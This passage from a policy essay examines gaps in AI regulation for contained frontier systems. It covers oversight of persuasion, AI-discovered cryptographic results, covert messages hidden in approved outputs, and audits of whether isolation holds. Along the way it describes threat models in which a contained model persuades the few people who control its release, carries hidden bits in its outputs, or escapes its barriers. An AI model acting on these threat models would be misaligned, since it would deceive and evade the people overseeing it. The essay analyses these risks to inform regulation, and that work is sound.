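Rules on manipulation can fail to cover a contained system at all. OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* in 2025. It now describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and considers monitoring after release the best remedy for many of the risks. Such monitoring makes sense for influence campaigns by customers, but a contained system may have no customers. The readers it could most usefully persuade are the few people who control its release gate.

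Rules about dangerous results mostly concern what a model could do, which companies test before release. A model can pass such a test and still find a fast factoring method a month later. Officials are aware of the problem, since the White House statement of December 3 repeated the government's view that recent cryptographic discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That judgment was about results the companies had already found. The accord does not require companies to ask anyone before starting a similar search.

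None of the European, Californian or federal duties described here mentions messages hidden in approved outputs. The exception is the optional NIST control, SC-31, which does not bind the companies. One reason may be that the rules grew out of concerns about theft and product safety, where an approved output is just a product. A rule could fairly easily require operators to state how many bits their releases can carry, much as SC-31 does for covert channels.

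Outside inspection has advanced further. OpenAI promises regular third-party audits of its security for models above its High threshold. It also lists certification under general standards such as ISO 27001, but those cover a company's security as a whole and were not designed to test whether a model can escape. OpenAI arranges outside tests of its safeguards against misuse or misalignment only if it thinks a release warrants them and good testers are available.

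Illinois now requires safety audits, and in October 2026 California created a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent evaluation. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the federal task force, has suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials keep the power to check compliance themselves. The task force is also building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and hacks, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, but this helps only with breaches that a company notices.

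An auditor checking a system's isolation could confirm from the firewall settings that a barrier exists. To find out whether the barrier works, the auditor would have to attack it from the inside with a capable model, as OpenAI did with its own agents in September. Neither the accord nor California's act requires a company to let an outsider run such a test.
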